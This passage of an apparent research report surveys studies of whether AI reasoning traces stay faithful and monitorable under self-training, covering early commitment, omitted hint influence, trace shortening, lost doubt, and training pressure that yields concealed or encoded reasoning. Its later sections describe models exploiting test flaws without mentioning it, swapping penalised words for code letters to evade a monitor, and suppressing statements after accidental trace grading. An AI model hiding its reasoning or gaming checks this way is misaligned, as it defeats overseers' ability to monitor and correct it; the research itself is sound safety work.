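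Such coincidences are fairly likely here because arithmetic wraps around at 23, leaving only 23 possible answers. A program that always answered 0 would be right about 15% of the time. But even if every wrong answer came with an invalid trace, at least 30% of the invalid traces on the hardest problems led to the right answer, so coincidence can't be the whole explanation.

Puduppully and colleagues warn that an invalid trace can still be faithful, and they did not measure faithfulness. The model may really have added the manatees, in which case the trace is an accurate record of a bad method. It may also have done useful reasoning that the trace doesn't show.

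The experiment varies problem difficulty, not the number of training rounds. But a self-training loop that moved on to these harder problems would keep all 750 traces.

A trace can be useful without being valid. The model trained on scrambled traces produced none that passed the checker, yet it solved three times as many 15-operation problems as the model trained without traces. A trace can also accompany correct answers without improving accuracy. Models trained on traces from unrelated problems answered 82% of questions within the training range correctly, compared with 88% for the model trained without traces.

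### Deciding early and writing on

Researchers use a probe, a small classifier that predicts a model's answer from its internal activations, to test whether the answer is settled before it appears in the trace. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, used a probe to predict whether a model would call a tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. When they pushed the activations towards the opposite decision, the model's behaviour changed in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test, and the trace often contained arguments for the new decision.

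*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes a similar experiment on final answers. When the researchers pushed models towards a wrong answer, the models sometimes invented false premises to support it and sometimes gave true premises from which the answer didn't follow. This is stronger evidence than a successful probe alone, which might detect only a leaning. The range from 7% to 79% suggests that only some early signals are decisive.

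How early a model settles on an answer depends on the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly a probe and a monitor that read only the trace each got better at predicting the final answer as the trace went on. A difference of 0 between the two rates means that the text reveals the answer as fast as the model appears to reach it. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU, a test that relies mostly on recall, and 0.012 on the graduate-level questions of GPQA Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 0.435 and 0.227, so the gap was smaller on the harder questions but still present.

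Boppana and colleagues also found signs of real deliberation. Models backtracked or announced a sudden realisation almost exclusively in responses where the probe showed large shifts in confidence.

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined nine models on seven benchmarks. At each reasoning step, they checked whether the model's internal signal for the correct answer had passed a threshold and whether that answer had appeared in the trace. The two checks agreed on 61.9% of steps. Of the mismatches, 58.0% occurred when the signal had already stabilised but the model was still writing. Replacing the text of such steps left accuracy almost unchanged.

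Those steps could still be checks on the answer, as in the tests that cut a trace short. Li and colleagues call these steps "confabulated", but they say the label describes the timing and does not rule out a role that their measure misses.

Their study also compared three Qwen2.5 models with versions that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The agreement between signal and trace barely changed in the 7-billion-parameter model, rose from 50.1% to 55.7% in the 14-billion one, and fell from 66.3% to 55.7% in the 32-billion one. These models learned from another model's traces, so this isn't self-training, but the results don't suggest that reasoning training always shifts the timing in one direction.

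The other early-commitment experiments use finished models, but Boppana and colleagues found that larger models settled on MMLU answers earlier, probably because they had already learned more of them. Many rounds of self-training on the same problems could also make a model settle earlier, because the problems become familiar. Probing the saved model from each round would test this.

### Leaving out what swayed the answer

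Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) planted hints in questions to test whether models omitted them from their reasoning. Reasoning models mentioned the hints in only 25% to 39% of the cases where they had demonstrably used them, according to *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026).

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) reports that in both Anthropic's study and a later one by Guan and colleagues, monitorability improved early in further reinforcement learning on outcomes alone, then levelled off or declined.

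Xiong and colleagues looked for the same pattern in two small reasoning models over 800 steps of RLVR on different kinds of data. Their score, based mostly on hint tests, is the share of real influences a monitor catches multiplied by the share of other cases it correctly leaves alone. When the models trained on mathematics, the score rose by up to 0.11 in the first 300 steps and then fell by 0.04. With science data, it rose by 0.06 and then stayed level. With a mixture of all the data, it rose by 0.15 and then by another 0.09.

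The early gains are probably somewhat inflated because they were measured on the best saved copy from the first 300 steps, and the best of several noisy scores tends to beat the starting score even if nothing has changed. Individual runs also varied. After training on science, one model became slightly less monitorable on science questions and much less monitorable on code.

Accuracy rose in most runs, but it had no consistent relationship with monitorability. Xiong and colleagues attribute the gains in monitorability mainly to more predictable responses and more attention to the prompt, which contains the hint. They did not find that answers relied more on the traces. So a model can get better at reporting hints without its answers depending more on its reasoning.

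### Do hard tasks force the reasoning into the trace?

If a task needs more consecutive steps than a model can carry out internally, the model can't settle on the answer first and write the reasoning afterwards. Korbak and colleagues give this as the first of two reasons for relying on traces. It is also the main reason to expect that the connection between trace and answer will weaken only on easy tasks.

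Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, quantify this argument using opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a network can do without passing through something readable, such as written text. They calculate upper bounds on it for Google's Gemma 3 models. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a version that ordinary post-training, including reinforcement learning, does not change. They find that this measure has grown slowly in open-weight models.

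By that measure, self-training can't raise the limit on unwritten reasoning, but it can teach a model to use its existing depth better. A problem that required written steps in the first round of training may no longer require them in the tenth.

Several of the experiments above support the argument from necessity. On hard science questions, R1's traces did not lag behind its internal answer. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, the model did much worse without reasoning on the tasks where its traces stayed influential or informative. Pengmei and colleagues gave their models questions that require linking one fact to the next, such as which country someone's employer is headquartered in. The model that wrote out the steps got essentially every new question right, while the model that answered directly got none.

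But a trace can be necessary without being valid or readable. On Puduppully and colleagues' hardest problems, traces raised accuracy from 18% to 58%, yet nearly a third of the correct answers followed an invalid trace. The partly scrambled traces also helped a great deal, although the scrambled part was unreadable. Li and colleagues found that traces tended to improve accuracy most in settings where the written answer and the internal signal were least closely aligned. These findings are compatible with R1's results if a model needs the first part of its trace and then keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer.

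Korbak and colleagues say that necessity does not guarantee monitorability, because other relevant reasoning may never appear in the trace. In October 2026, Bürger and colleagues tested this with medical diagnoses and other classification tasks. They distinguish four levels of necessity and illustrate them with a monitor that looks for the influence of a patient's age.

| Level | What the model needs the trace for | Example |
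| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Possibly nothing | The model could give the diagnosis at once. |
| 1 | Reaching the answer | It has to convert laboratory values in writing, but can take age into account at the end. |
| 2 | Processing the influence | Age subtly biases the written reasoning along the way. |
| 3 | A run of consecutive steps devoted mainly to the influence | It has to reason at length about age. |

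To establish level 1, they made the model answer without a trace and kept only cases where it gave the correct diagnosis with a probability below 1%. They then sampled at least a thousand traces with a fact about the patient in the prompt and as many without it. Suppose the model is right 50% of the time with the fact and 40% without it. At least a fifth of the correct answers with the fact must then owe something to it:

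minimum share influenced = (accuracy with the fact − accuracy without it) / accuracy with the fact

The 19% given earlier for the patient's sex is this minimum, averaged over thyroid diagnoses by an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The minimum for an entry called "query on thyroxine" was 24%. The traces almost never presented either fact as a reason, and merely repeating it from the prompt did not count as doing so. The model could not have given these answers before it started writing, so the traces did not simply justify an answer it already had.

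The model might still have done most of its reasoning in the trace and let sex influence the answer only at the end. Bürger and colleagues checked this with traces written without the fact. They found the point in each trace after which the model's answer no longer changed, then inserted the fact into the prompt and left the trace as it was. This shifted the answers by only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence therefore depended on the model writing the trace with the fact in the prompt, which puts these failures at level 2.

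Zaman and Srivastava's objection that a short trace has to leave out some influences applies here too. Bürger and colleagues considered only facts that changed the success rate by more than 8 percentage points, and they assume that any such fact belongs among the key reasons. That seems reasonable for a diagnosis, but it is a judgment about what a trace should contain. A model that named every fact in the prompt as a reason would also get a perfect score. They tested only harmless behaviours, in models with at most 31 billion parameters.

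The result is consistent with the best evidence in favour of monitoring. Emmons and colleagues (2025) found that monitors almost always succeeded when a model needed its trace, but Bürger and colleagues think those tests were very likely at level 3, where the monitored behaviour took many steps. A complicated plan to sabotage a program might take that many, but a bias towards one diagnosis does not. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work when the run of steps is long enough and nothing pushes the model to hide or garble its reasoning. But even when an influence takes many steps, the model isn't forced to name it, because it may be able to do the computation while writing about something else.

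## Reasoning that gets shorter or disappears

Training can also shorten a trace. The three-line pencil example could shrink to this:

> 4 × 12 + 10 − 18 = 40.

The trace no longer includes the running totals 48 and 58, so the model now has to compute them internally. Any preference for short text favours this version. A trace can also get shorter without shifting any computation inside the model, if training removes only words that didn't contribute to the computation. Both cases look the same on a chart of trace length.

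### What training removes first

In *Self-Training Elicits Concise Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Munkhbat, Ho and colleagues (2025) sampled 16 solutions to each training question from each of five small models, then fine-tuned each model on its own shortest correct solutions. This shortened output on GSM8K by about 13%. To shorten it further, they gave each model eight short GPT-4o solutions as examples when generating its training data. Output then fell by 36% on GSM8K and 24% on MATH, a set of competition problems. Average accuracy went from 78.1% to 75.9% on GSM8K and from 46.4% to 47.4% on MATH.

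The text they describe as redundant is mostly repeated phrasing and wordy explanation, and the trained models still wrote more on harder questions. By contrast, fine-tuning on bare answers reduced accuracy to 19.7% on GSM8K and 15.1% on MATH, so the models could not immediately do without most of the remaining steps.

Some ways of cutting reasoning also do less damage than others. *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* (2026) trained a Mistral-7B student on reasoning traces pruned to various lengths. At equal length, the student did best with traces pruned by a greedy method, which makes the best single cut at each step.

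Shortening over several rounds can also remove real steps. In *Can Language Models Learn to Skip Steps?*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) first trained models on complete solutions, each with an instruction giving the number of steps. In every later round, they asked the models for fewer steps, kept the short solutions with correct answers, and mixed them with the original full ones. They then trained a second model on the mixture without any instruction about length.

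One task was algebra in unfamiliar symbols. At first, when told to leave out one step, Llama 2 reached the right answer 8% of the time. The training loop built on those successes until the model could produce correct shortened solutions in over 90% of cases. After five rounds, the model trained without length instructions used 2.43 steps on average instead of 3.19, and its accuracy on familiar kinds of problem was 99.80% instead of 99.87%. On addition, steps fell from 2.86 to 1.46 because the model had begun to add several digits at once, so less of the work appeared in the text.

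Answers stayed stable during this self-training, but the researchers explicitly asked the model to be brief. For addition and a task about following turns, they also had to supply some shortened solutions to start the loop. When they ran the algebra loop for nine rounds with another model, the number of steps levelled off above zero.

### Removing every step on purpose

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, removed written reasoning entirely with a method they call stepwise internalisation. They first trained a model to write full solutions. They then deleted a few tokens from the start of each solution, trained the model to adjust, and repeated this until only the question and answer remained.

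For 12 × 34, the written steps are 48 + 360. The researchers reverse the digits of each number, so the steps become "8 4 + 0 6 3" and the answer becomes "8 0 4". In the next stage, the model has to go straight from the question to "4 + 0 6 3". In later stages it goes straight to "+ 0 6 3", and finally to the answer.

| Model and task | Writes all steps | Steps removed in stages | Trained without steps |
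| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Small, 5-digit × 5-digit | 100% | 95% | 1% |
| GPT-2 Small, 9-digit × 9-digit | 100% | 99% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Small, GSM8K | 41% | 30% | 13% |
| Phi-3 (3.8 billion parameters), GSM8K | 74% | 31% | 28% |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 68% | 51% | 38% |

A 12-layer model with 117 million parameters learned to multiply nine-digit numbers without writing out its 246-token reasoning trace, and lost one point of accuracy. The GSM8K solutions in this experiment were about 20 tokens long, but removing them reduced accuracy much more. The length of a trace is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can learn to work without it. Much of the difference is probably because multiplication repeats one procedure, while each word problem needs its own plan.

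Deleting from the end of the trace worked much worse than deleting from the beginning. Deng and colleagues suspect that a model can spread the work of early steps across the whole question, whereas later steps depend on earlier ones and leave only a few positions for the work. Training failed when they deleted 16 tokens per pass through the data instead of 8. The model never succeeded at 11-digit multiplication with all the steps removed, but a partly shortened trace still gave over 70% accuracy at four times the speed.

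The solutions came from programs and existing datasets, not from the models, and the schedule forced the steps out. The experiment shows how far internalisation can go, but gives little evidence of how far it would go under an ordinary answer filter. The steps it removed were also ones the model needs. If a model has already settled on its answer, as in the experiments on early commitment, the text that follows may be easy to remove wherever it appears.

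### When a model can do the steps internally

*Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning, concludes that the number of layers in a model strictly limits how many steps it can perform without writing them out. That limit applies to steps that must happen one after another, but many of the steps that models write out don't have to be done in sequence.

A simple case is parity, the task of saying whether the number of ones in certain secret positions of a string is odd. In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) arrange the work as a tree that combines positions in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on. They prove that a simplified transformer can learn the task with written intermediate results, then stop writing out one level of the tree per training stage as one layer takes over each level. For 16 positions, four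 layers and four stages replace a chain of 15 results.

In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for a single-layer network that adds up all the relevant digits at once and applies a built-in function that distinguishes odd totals from even ones. So a network doesn't need as many layers as the tree has levels. The number it needs depends on whether it can find a parallel route to the answer and on how much each layer can do.

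The experiments used counters, which start at some number and repeatedly add an input, wrapping around at a fixed size as a clock does at 12. The transformers had to give the final position after 15 to 25 additions. They failed when trained on questions and answers alone but succeeded when trained with every intermediate position. Removing those positions in stages often worked too, in some cases with only one layer. At a fixed number of parameters, wider networks did better than deeper ones, which suggests the models don't simply carry out one written step per layer.

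Counters of prime size were harder to internalise. The proposed reason is that a network can split a counter of size 15 into counters of size 3 and 5 and run them side by side, which is impossible for 11 or 13. This can't be the whole explanation, because 16 was also easier than 11, and splitting doesn't help with 16.

### Losing the expression of doubt

Some of the text that looks like padding consists of remarks such as "Wait" or "maybe". Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, tested what happens when a model learns to leave them out. They told each model to proceed "without expressing uncertainty or doubt", collected 800 of its traces that reached the correct answer, and fine-tuned it on them in a single round of self-distillation. They then tested the models on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition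 for strong high-school students.

| Model | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 50.0% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 16.7% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 16.7% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.3% | 6.7% |

AIME has 30 questions a year, so the largest model went from 24 correct answers to 13. The drops for Qwen3-14B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B are only two questions each and could easily be noise, but all five models got worse after training only on correct answers.

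Kim and colleagues attribute this to "silent divergence", in which a model makes a wrong assumption and every later step follows from it, so no contradiction arises to prompt a correction. A remark like "Wait, is that correct?" can prompt the model to recheck earlier steps even when nothing seems wrong. A model that has learned not to write such remarks carries on to the wrong answer.

To test this, they cut failed traces short, inserted a brief expression of doubt, and let the model continue. About 15% of the failures then ended in the right answer. Some failures also recover when the model generates a new continuation with nothing inserted. When the cut came 90% of the way through, this almost never happened, but inserting doubt still helped. In another test, blocking nine words such as "wait" and "perhaps" while the models were answering lowered performance by around 10%, although the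 models sometimes found other ways to express doubt.

The theory behind the explanation is weaker than the experiments. It assumes that doubt the model doesn't write down has no effect on later text, but a transformer can draw on the internal states of earlier tokens as it writes. The proof that occasional doubt leads to the right answer also assumes that each expression of doubt makes the answer more certain by at least a fixed amount. In practice, however, when reasoning models questioned a step that had no visible error, the step was correct about three times out of four. The doubts may still be worthwhile, because the remaining quarter catch mistakes that would otherwise be missed.

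The 800-trace experiment also lacks a control to show whether fine-tuning on 800 ordinary traces would have done harm too. A follow-up by an overlapping team, *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026), includes this control for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The model scored 54.8% on AIME 2024 originally, 51.0% after training on 800 of its own ordinary correct traces, and 20.2% after training on 800 correct traces it had written while shown a full solution.

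The model has little uncertainty when its input includes the solution. The researchers measured this on 100 problems by varying the input. The last column below is derived from the two before it.

| What the model saw besides the question | Correct | Tokens | Doubt words | Doubt words per 1,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| A solution without its reasoning trace | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
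| Its own response, written earlier with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| The full solution with its reasoning trace | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

The traces expressed doubt less often even relative to their length, so they changed in style as well as size. A model that learns to write this way sounds as confident as someone who has seen the solution, but at test time it has no solution to see. STaR's third step carries the same risk, but the effect should be smaller because that step supplies only the answer, which is a much weaker hint than a full solution.

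Traces written from a solution differ from ordinary ones in how much they explore, as well as in how much doubt they express. Kim and colleagues therefore ran ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty on doubt words. Responses became shorter and accuracy fell, though less than with self-distillation. This is the best evidence that losing doubt causes part of the decline. The penalty may also have discouraged the checking that tends to follow doubt words, but that is close to what the explanation predicts.

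Most of the follow-up uses a continuous form of self-distillation. The model writes a response, and a teacher, which is a copy of the model that is also given the solution, rates how likely each token is. Training moves the model's probabilities towards the teacher's. Keeping the teacher fixed limits the pull towards confident text. If the teacher is a slowly updated copy of the model in training, the two make each other more confident, and both length and accuracy fall further. Repeated self-training could form a similar loop whenever the model is given extra information to write its own training data, since a more confident model will write more confident data.

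### Narrow training and broad training

Other researchers had found that the same kind of self-distillation shortens responses and improves accuracy, for example in chemistry. Kim and colleagues think the difference comes from task coverage, the range of problem types in the training and test questions. The chemistry set had 2,400 questions but only six types, and the test questions came from the same six types. The mathematics set had 14,000 distinct problems, and the test problems came from separate competitions.

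They checked this by training Qwen3-8B on 1, 8, 64, 128 or 512 mathematics questions. With up to 128 questions, self-distillation quickly reached high scores on the training questions and made responses up to eight times shorter. With 512, the shorter responses began to limit even the training score. On AIME 2024 and other new problems, performance fell most after training on the smaller sets. Ordinary reinforcement learning showed no such reversal, and its results on new problems improved as the training set grew.

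Doubt in a model's reasoning is useful when its first approach might be wrong. A model trained repeatedly on the same few questions can learn which approach works for each, so doubt helps it little. Training on a small set can therefore easily remove this behaviour, even though it would be useful on other questions.

Baumann, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026), in *On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers*, separated the effect on style from the effect on correctness by also training models away from a teacher. Each token of a response gets the score

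A = log p_teacher − log p_student

where the two probabilities are those that the teacher and the model in training give to that token. Attraction makes tokens with a high score more likely. Repulsion reverses the sign, so it favours tokens that the teacher would avoid, which include many expressions of doubt.

Training Qwen3-4B, with its thinking mode off, toward a teacher that had seen a correct solution shortened its responses and raised accuracy on the training problems. Average accuracy on six other mathematics tests stayed roughly flat. This effect is milder than the fall Kim and colleagues report, perhaps because responses in this mode express less doubt for the training to remove.

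Training a model away from a teacher that had seen a wrong solution made its responses longer. Accuracy rose sharply at first, largely because the model returned to its thinking mode, but it never exceeded that of the same model with thinking switched on. Responses then grew until they hit the 28,000-token limit, and accuracy collapsed. In a related run on a model with no thinking mode, training away from a teacher that had seen a correct solution more than doubled response length, from 3,800 to 9,300 tokens. Accuracy on other tests rose only from 63.8% to 64.2%, so more doubt is not enough by itself to improve accuracy much.

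Combining the two forces worked better. If the model moves towards a teacher with a correct solution and equally strongly away from one with a wrong solution, its own probability drops out of the formula:

A = ½ · log( p_correct / p_wrong )

Both teachers are biased toward confident text, so that bias largely cancels out. The remainder depends mostly on which tokens belong to a correct solution. Accuracy improved on both training and test problems, and length grew only gradually.

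The cancellation depends on the teachers' input. In a word puzzle about grouping anagrams, when that input included earlier attempts with their full reasoning, the model's thinking grew from about 6,000 tokens to 12,800. When the researchers removed the reasoning from those attempts, the model's thinking shrank to about 1,200 tokens.

On the same puzzle, plain attraction shortened responses and still improved test accuracy. The test included larger puzzles than the training set, but all of them were of one kind, which fits the task-coverage explanation.

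### Empty and broken traces

Reasoning models usually write a reasoning trace between special markers before responding to the user. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) studied what happens to the trace when such a model learns from data without traces. They fine-tuned four open reasoning models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on chemistry questions from SciKnowEval, a science benchmark. Each training response contained an explanation and an answer, but no reasoning trace. The models did not write these responses themselves, so this is ordinary fine-tuning rather than self-training.

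A trace counted as valid if it was complete, not empty, and separable from the response. The researchers classed failures as empty, missing or cut off. This requirement is much weaker than validity elsewhere in this report, since a trace full of errors would pass. The table gives the share of valid traces after training, using each model's default format for data without traces.

| Model | Chemistry | GSM8K |
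| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 60% |
| Nemotron-7B | 0% | about 100% |
| Llama-R1-8B | 0% | 58% |
| Olmo-3-7B | about 60% | 45% |

For Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, accuracy on the chemistry questions rose to between 50% and 57% while well-formed traces disappeared, so someone who checked only the answers would have judged the training successful.

On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B's overall accuracy fell to 80%, but it was right 98% of the time when it wrote a well-formed trace. These figures imply that it was right only about 53% of the time when it didn't. The gap suggests that the model could still reason well but had become less likely to do so. It doesn't prove that the missing traces caused the errors, because the model may have skipped or broken off its reasoning on harder questions.

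Small formatting choices had large effects. When the training data for Llama-R1-8B included an empty pair of markers rather than no markers, 71% of chemistry traces and all GSM8K traces stayed well-formed. Qwen3-8B did better without the markers. Excluding the empty section from the training loss also preserved many traces, though it worked less well for some models.

The models had learned from responses with explanations, so they may still have written useful steps after the empty trace. By this report's definition, such steps are also part of the chain of thought, but a monitor that reads only the marked section would miss them.

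Self-training could preserve this failure even if it didn't cause it, because a filter that checks only final answers would let empty traces through. Checking that each trace is complete and non-empty would take almost no extra work.

### Stable on which questions?

In the counter experiments, Tsilivis and colleagues also tested inputs whose total was unusually high or low. Models that wrote out every position were almost as accurate on these as on ordinary inputs. As training removed more of the written positions, accuracy on the unusual inputs fell steadily in the runs they plotted, even though many internalised models were nearly perfect on ordinary ones. Each written step adds only two small numbers, so the size of the total doesn't matter. A model that adds everything at once has to handle the total itself, and it has seldom seen extreme totals in training.

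Shortening doesn't always have this effect. Liu and colleagues found that after five rounds of step-skipping, Llama 2's accuracy on algebra problems with more variables than it had trained on rose from 85.9% to 90.7%. On addition with longer numbers, it rose from almost zero to 14.0%. Their loop kept the original full solutions in every round and removed only some of the steps, which may be why the models retained a method that worked on longer problems. Their new questions were also longer than the training questions, while those in the counter experiments had unusual totals.

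Anyone who claims that answers stay stable therefore has to specify which questions they mean. Accuracy can hold on the training questions, on unseen questions of the same types, or on different and harder types. The evidence from self-distillation shows that accuracy can rise on the training questions while falling on the different and harder types. An overall score can hide that fall. If one test question in ten is of a new type and accuracy on those falls from 55% to 20%, the overall score drops by only 3.5 points.

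Short traces are harder to interpret in frontier models that can solve more without writing, because they may reflect real skill or a shortcut that works only on familiar questions. Testing every checkpoint on all three groups, with and without a trace, would help distinguish the two. A self-training loop already produces the share of traces that pass the answer filter without extra testing, but this measure covers only the training questions.

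## Training pressure on the trace, concealment and encoded reasoning

Besides penalising long traces, developers penalise certain content, score the reasoning for quality, and discard training examples that read badly. Suppose a developer penalises any pencil trace that shows the running total of 58. The model could omit the 58 and do that addition internally. It could replace 58 with an invented word, which would be encoded reasoning because the model still uses the text to reason but outsiders can't read it. Or it could encode the total in the wording of a pleasant paragraph about the school. Encoded reasoning is steganographic when it also passes for ordinary text, as that paragraph would.

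An answer filter would keep all three traces. For a monitor, the omission leaves nothing to find, the invented word at least looks suspicious, and the paragraph about the school gives false reassurance. Omission also works only if the model can solve the problem without writing the step down, while encoding could work even when it can't, because the step is still in the trace.

### Direct pressure

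Training that rewards or penalises the trace as well as the answer is called process supervision. *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT*, an undated review of published training pipelines, found it in several open models. DeepSeek rewarded R1 for keeping its traces in one language, and later trained it with a harmlessness reward model that evaluated the traces as well as the outputs. MiniMax trained M1's traces so heavily against a reward model that M1 learned to exploit the reward model's bias towards long traces. The developers often don't disclose whether their reward models are given the trace.

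Filters on training data apply the same kind of pressure less visibly. DeepSeek dropped R1 traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code before fine-tuning on the rest. The Qwen team removed traces that showed guesswork or contradicted the final answer. According to the review, if the answer check has a flaw and a judge also rejects reasoning that looks bad, the two filters together favour examples in which the model misbehaves without mentioning it.

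Suppose 1,000 programs pass a set of tests, 100 of them by exploiting a flaw in the tests. In 80 of those 100 cases, the exploit is explicit in the trace. A judge that reads the traces removes those 80 programs, which cuts exploits from 10% of the training set to about 2%, but none of the 20 remaining exploits is explicit in its trace.

If exploits always pass the tests and honest attempts pass half the time, the ratio of silent exploits to honest solutions then doubles each round. With exact refitting, silent exploits make up 59% of the training set after six more rounds, and the judge flags none of them.

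### Penalising a statement

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found a similar pattern in reinforcement learning when they included a monitor's verdict on the trace in the reward. Schulz (2025) writes in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* that this could improve task performance and suppress unwanted behaviour to some degree, but could also teach models to stop writing about the behaviour while continuing to engage in it.

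This result is evidence only that the model left reasoning out of its trace. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) points out that nobody showed that the model was using the suppressed reasoning for any computation. The model may never have needed to write down its plan.

Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, penalised words that the model needed. They rewarded correct answers and reduced the reward whenever a simple text search found forbidden strings in the trace.

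| Task | What they penalised | What replaced it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiply two numbers | Symbols and words for multiplication | Synonyms, then a look-alike symbol that was not on the list |
| Track a coin through a series of flips | The names of its two sides | Unrelated letters, which differed between runs |
| Answer questions about what people in a story think | The characters' names | Nicknames and other stand-ins |

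For multiplication, the researchers extended the list of forbidden strings twice, the second time to about 70, and each time the model switched to an expression that was still allowed.

They used the coin task to check that the model relied on the code to reach its answers. When they started the trace with a fixed code letter for the first flip, accuracy fell from 98% to about 55%. Starting it with the same words but no letter left accuracy at 98%. If the fixed letter was wrong in half the problems, a model that always relied on it would have scored about 50%, so this model nearly always relied on it.

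The story task is one of the few experiments in which answers stayed stable while the traces changed. The model could already answer reasonably well before training, and its score stayed roughly level overall. At first, character names almost disappeared from the traces and the score dipped. The score recovered as the model began to use stand-ins, and the use of real names settled somewhere between its original level and the early low. Almost as soon as the penalty began, the model also used stand-ins for names it had not seen in training, so it had learned a general way to avoid names, not just substitutes for the ones on the list.

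Skaf and colleagues worry that a mild penalty, such as one for swearing, could teach a model to conceal more serious things. Their experiment doesn't test that, since it only shows concealment spreading from some names to others.

The model also needed some help to produce the code for the coin task, and only one of three runs learned it within six hours. The researchers introduced the penalties only after the model could solve the task, and they penalised very short responses so that the model couldn't avoid the other penalties by writing nothing.

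Skaf and colleagues call these traces steganographic because the text search misses them and the model relies on them. Schulz and colleagues use the word only for reasoning that appears to be about something else, and call these traces encoded. The narrower definition is more useful for oversight. Someone who sees two letters alternating in a trace about coin flips will notice that they are odd and probably guess what they stand for.

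What a model learns probably depends on what the monitor penalizes. Schulz expects a penalty on certain topics to produce new vocabulary for them, and a penalty on anything suspicious or incomprehensible to push models towards innocent-looking text. Emmons and colleagues found that monitors did well when models needed their traces, but they also trained models directly against a monitor. Schulz reports that enough of this training let the models evade the monitor completely.

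### Graders that saw the trace by accident

In reinforcement learning, another language model often grades each attempt. If the grader's input includes the trace by mistake, the trace influences the reward.

OpenAI accidentally graded chains of thought while training several recent models with reinforcement learning. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined OpenAI's account in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts. OpenAI found no easily measurable effect of the traces on the grades, and its monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected training.

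Redwood Research estimates that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern Redwood would otherwise have had. Part of the remaining doubt is about scale, because OpenAI's comparison could have missed a grader whose verdict changed 1% of the time because of the trace. Redwood roughly guesses that the whole training run might have covered ten trillion tokens. If so, traces could have decided the reward for up to 1.5 billion of them, more than in almost any research on how quickly such training does damage.

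A general monitorability score may also miss the loss of something rare. Suppose the model mentioned a harmful goal in one affected trace in a thousand, and the grader marked down only those traces. Training could remove the mentions without changing the score. Redwood puts the chance that the models learned to suppress concerning statements at perhaps 3%. OpenAI's experiments with deliberately graded traces found little effect, even though most of them had more affected samples than any of the released models. Redwood finds this evidence compelling for the properties tested, such as how confident a trace sounds, but thinks grading could affect rare admissions differently.

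Anthropic accidentally exposed the reasoning trace to the reward more than once. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that this happened in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. A later estimate from the company's August 2026 risk report, cited in thezvi's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), counts exposed episodes that the company then trained on: 5.1% for Mythos Preview, 2.7% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 1.4% for Opus 4.7, and less than 0.3% for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8.

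According to thezvi, Anthropic believes the exposure substantially damaged the monitorability of Mythos Preview, as measured by the sabotage test SHADE-Arena, but sees no sign that the model's traces became less faithful. OpenAI reached a more reassuring conclusion about a smaller exposure. The models, graders and tests all differed, so the two cases don't establish how much exposure is safe.

### Pressure through the output

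Training can affect the trace even when graders don't see it, because the same weights produce both the trace and the output. Marks and colleagues (2025) call this feedback spillover and identify two routes for it, which Schulz describes.

In conditional spillover, penalising an output also selects against traces that make that output more likely. Suppose the judge in the 1,000-program example reads only the final outputs, and the output mentions the exploit in half the cases where the trace announces it and never otherwise. The judge then removes 40 of the 80 examples whose traces announce the exploit and none of the 20 whose traces don't. The share of exploits that the trace doesn't announce rises from 20% to 33%, even though nobody has read a trace.

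Parametric spillover works through the weights. A model that learns not to discuss something in its outputs becomes less likely to discuss it anywhere, including in its trace. In Schulz's example, penalising mentions of cheating in the output can also suppress them in the trace while the model goes on cheating. Schulz considers it unclear whether this indirect pressure could lead to encoded reasoning. Hadida and colleagues (2026) later found that concealment learned from supervision of outputs can carry over to tasks the model was not trained on.

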